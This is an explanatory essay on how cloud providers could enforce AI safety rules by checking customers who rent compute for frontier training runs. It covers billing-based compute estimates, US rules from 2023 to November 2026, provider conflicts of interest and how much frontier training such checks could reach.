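Suppose a start-up asks a cloud provider for 40,000 H100s for three months, enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Before granting access, the provider would check who owns the start-up and ask for proof that it had notified the government. It would also record the chips and hours used. If the start-up had declared that it was training many small models, but the chips' activity suggested that they were all training one, the provider would ask for an explanation and could refer the case to the regulator. If the start-up had broken the law, the provider could end its access. Throughout, the provider would also guard the model against theft,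 because a thief wouldn't follow the rules that bind the developer.

Governments already use private companies to enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board, and banks keep records of their customers and report suspicious payments. Far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can offer bank accounts, so a government would have fewer to supervise.

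Providers are already equipped for some of this work, because they keep detailed records for billing and fixing faults and can close an account at any time. Their usual security stops opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues thought it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Providers also can't block a particular model, because finding it would require looking at the customer's code.

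### What a provider can see

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | Can a customer hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who is renting, or who claims to be | Yes, with false papers or a shell company |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The largest run the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the chips are training one model or answering requests | Partly, by running the job inefficiently |
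| Code and training data | No, by design | What the model is for | Already hidden |
| Work done with other providers | No | The full size of a divided job | Already hidden |

The billing records are more useful than they look. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can't do more than about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, even at full speed:

1,000 chips × 30 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24

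If a customer's rented computing comes to about a quarter of the EU's threshold, the provider can ignore that customer without checking anything else. Very few customers rent enough to need a closer look. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s working at 34 percent of their top speed. If that top speed is 10^15 operations a second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough, so a rule based on the 60,000 figure would miss some runs.

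Working out what a large customer is doing is harder. Training a big model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and produces regular bursts of traffic between them, with little traffic to the outside. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that cloud companies often already collect data on chip use and network traffic. In one experiment, researchers used records of more than 3,000 GPU jobs to train a program that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

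A program that identifies customers' jobs with 95 percent accuracy would be less useful in practice than it sounds. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which the regulator wants to know about. The program would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 of the others, so about five in every six flags would be false. The researchers also ran most of the test jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and real customers' jobs vary more. For these reasons, Heim and colleagues would ask customers to declare what they're doing and have staff follow up the doubtful cases.

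A customer can also try to disguise a training run, for instance by using the chips in an unusual and wasteful way. If that made a $230 million run 20 percent less efficient, it would add about $58 million to the bill. This would deter most companies, but perhaps not one backed by a government.

A developer can stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting a training run between cloud providers. If the run needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the developer can do half with one provider, save the partly trained model, and finish with another. Neither provider would record a run above 10^26, and the developer would lose almost no speed because the two sites don't have to work at the same time. Heim and colleagues considered large-scale splitting impractical because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten large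 providers to stay under a threshold set just above today's models. But a developer whose run is only slightly over the threshold needs just two providers.

One proposal is for cloud providers to track how fast each customer uses computing power, as well as the total. A customer that split a very large training run among several providers could still be using tens of thousands of chips at once with each of them, which is unusual enough to report. Providers could also compare records, but they would need a way to do it that protects their customers and doesn't break antitrust law.

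### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers closely guard the size and timing of their training runs, but cloud providers know both for their own customers. Developers may fear that requiring providers to report this information would help competitors or foreign spies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records to themselves and share information with the government only when the law requires them to report a run or when they have good reason to suspect a violation.

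"Confidential computing" might allow more detailed checks. Nvidia's H100 and some other chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into. The chip can then issue a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test and got a particular result, without showing anyone the model. In 2024 nobody had fully tested the method on real training runs, so a regulator couldn't yet rely on it.

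Privacy law causes less trouble if the checks apply only to the largest customers, since laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect people, and these customers are companies. Checks across borders are harder, because European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. In 2022, US intelligence orders gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, so a European company might reasonably worry that an American cloud provider would have to hand over other data too. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report large customers to the customers' own governments, under agreements between allies.

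Safety rules for cloud companies also hurt competition, because a large provider can spread the expense of lawyers, identity checks and monitoring software over more customers than a small one can. Heim and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, because the rules they propose would apply only to providers that can host runs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. They are right about a rule aimed at 10^26 operations, but a much lower limit would cover many of the specialist GPU clouds that university groups and small companies use.

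### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave cloud companies a small part in US policy. Anyone who owned or was building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, had to tell the government where it was. The rule covered companies that train on their own chips as well as those that rent them out. But a cluster a third of that size can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months, so the rule would have missed some important sites.

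The order also told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. The department proposed rules for this in January 2024. American developers were to report their own training runs, and cloud companies were not asked to check those reports. The proposed rules also gave cloud companies no explicit power to stop a dangerous training run. The government could make them cut off foreign customers only over malicious cyber activity.

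The proposal went further than safety required in one respect, because it would have made providers verify every foreign customer, even someone renting a single ordinary server. A government advisory committee on telecommunications had warned that such checks would do little against hackers and would hurt American companies abroad.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Proposed rules aren't binding, so providers never had to file the training reports.

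A week before the revocation, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, had also issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It set worldwide limits on AI chips and controlled the export of the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule affected cloud companies because a foreign customer could train such a model on American machines and then take the weights abroad. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers were expected to ask customers whether they planned to do this and to apply for a license if necessary. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

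### The November 2026 rule

US policy then turned from safety to China. In a 2009 opinion, which it confirmed in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security held that renting out computing power over the internet wasn't subject to export law, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Those subsidiaries could still rent the same chips from other companies.

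The bureau closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers later needs a license too. Data centers that already had such customers got until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

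The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion too high, unless the buyer is an American company. Moonshot's abandoned $150 million deal was for chips in Indonesia.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", in one data center or several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000:

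12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been nearly three times over this limit. But a patient developer could do a lot while staying under it. In a year at a third of their top speed, 750 H100s can do

750 × 31.5 million seconds × 10^15 ÷ 3 ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 operations

This is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5. A run of that size would take about nine months, too slow for a company trying to stay a few months behind the leaders. But the company could run its experiments in several unconnected data centers and keep its chips at home for the final run.

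The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose products or posts for users. Online retailers and social media companies need a lot of compute for these, and the bureau sees little danger in them. To apply the exemption, a provider has to know what the customer's work is for, which it can't easily see. According to Epoch AI, many recommenders now use large Transformer models, the same basic design as language models. A social media company could rent chips for recommendations and use some to train a chatbot, and its provider might not notice.

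Still, this is the first US rule in force that makes providers around the world check their customers at this scale. Data centers have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, and foreign data centers have a strong reason to comply because they need American chips. Heim and colleagues had suggested using access to chips as leverage to bring other countries into a shared system of safety checks.

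As a safety measure, however, the rule uses the wrong criterion. The bureau's stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using rented machines to get around limits on shipping chips. The rule therefore applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, and providers have no duty to ask about safety tests. It would not cover an American start-up that trains a dangerous model in Malaysia. Because the license requirement applies to exports, the rule also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, which the 2024 proposal addressed.

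### Owners with something to lose

Some cloud companies own part of the AI developers they would have to monitor, whereas banks rarely own a large part of their customers. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by 2036. If Amazon's staff found that Anthropic had trained a large model without reporting it, telling the government could cost Amazon sales and reduce the value of its stake. Microsoft is in the same position with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues say that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

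A cloud company that competes with a lab would be tempted to enforce safety rules too strictly. Google, which makes Gemini, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both rent chips to Anthropic while selling competing models. If they had a duty to stop unsafe projects, either could use it as a pretext to interrupt a competitor's training run at a bad moment. Even if they never abused that power, they could learn from the records when the competitor's next model was coming. The FTC's study found that cloud companies already valued what they learned about labs' plans through their partnerships.

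Both problems shrink if the provider has little to decide. The law could set fixed triggers, such as a number of chips and hours, and require the provider to send the figures straight to a regulator. Only the regulator could then order a shutdown, and the customer could appeal. A provider might still falsify the figures, so Heim and colleagues would add surprise inspections, protection for employees who report wrongdoing, a register to which sellers must report advanced chip sales, and perhaps licenses for the providers themselves.

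Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which helps enforcement a little because each company would have to hide its part of an unreported training run. But each company sees only its own part, so a regulator would have to combine their information.

### How much of frontier training could the checks reach?

No public source lists where each frontier model was trained. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using in December 2025.

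| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | Microsoft (a shareholder), Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | Amazon and Google (both shareholders) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | only its parent company |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% | only Meta itself |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 10% | only xAI itself |

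OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost everything, had about 48 percent of the total. The estimates are uncertain, and the share would be 30 percent if the two companies were at the bottom of their ranges and the others at the top, or 64 percent in the reverse case. Errors that large are unlikely to all push the share in the same direction, so "about half" is a fair summary.

Much less of this compute is visible to a provider with no stake in the customer. Anthropic's two main providers were both shareholders. That leaves OpenAI's 28 percent of the five developers' compute, minus whatever came from Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder. If Microsoft supplied half of OpenAI's compute, only 14 percent of the total came from a provider without shares in the lab that used it.

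Epoch AI's figures are only a stand-in for training because they also include research and inference, which companies may divide differently between rented and owned chips. That division is also changing. Meta has signed contracts to rent from Google and CoreWeave, and Google now rents chips from SpaceX, so some of the training in the lower half of the table may move to rented machines. Anthropic, however, planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026 and has plans for its own data centers, so no cloud provider would be able to see some of its work.

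For Google, Meta and SpaceX, the checks amount to a company reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues propose direct inspections and the same duties for these companies, so that none could escape by calling its training "internal use". That means sending government inspectors into a few companies, which a regulator can do without help from cloud providers. Google and Meta alone own about a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), though their leading labs may use less than half of that share.

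Other governments mostly can't enforce safety rules through Chinese cloud companies. The November rule can make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, but it can't make Alibaba report to Washington about a customer in Beijing. Heim and colleagues list China among the governments that were developing reporting requirements for AI companies and compute providers. But a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help with state intelligence work when told to, so other governments would have trouble trusting Chinese providers' reports. Limits on chip exports, the main way to press China to cooperate, will become less effective as Chinese chips improve.

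Checks on customers could add more among the developers behind the leaders, where regulators know less. A run of the size of Kimi K2.5's takes 2,000 H100s about 100 days. The five American labs left at most about 10 million working H100-equivalents for everyone else at the end of 2025, so no more than 5,000 customers could have had 2,000 each:

10 million ÷ 2,000 = 5,000

The true number must be far lower, because Google and Meta use many of those chips for advertising and other products, and many customers rent only a few. Identity checks and declarations would be manageable for a few hundred companies. At this level, the providers would also have fewer conflicts of interest, since they don't own shares in most of these customers. Governments would probably first learn of a new developer this way.

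No similar approach works for people who modify a finished model. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes only a few days of cheap training. Providers rent small machines to thousands of customers, many for an hour or a day at a time, so an order for this training would look the same as the hospital's.
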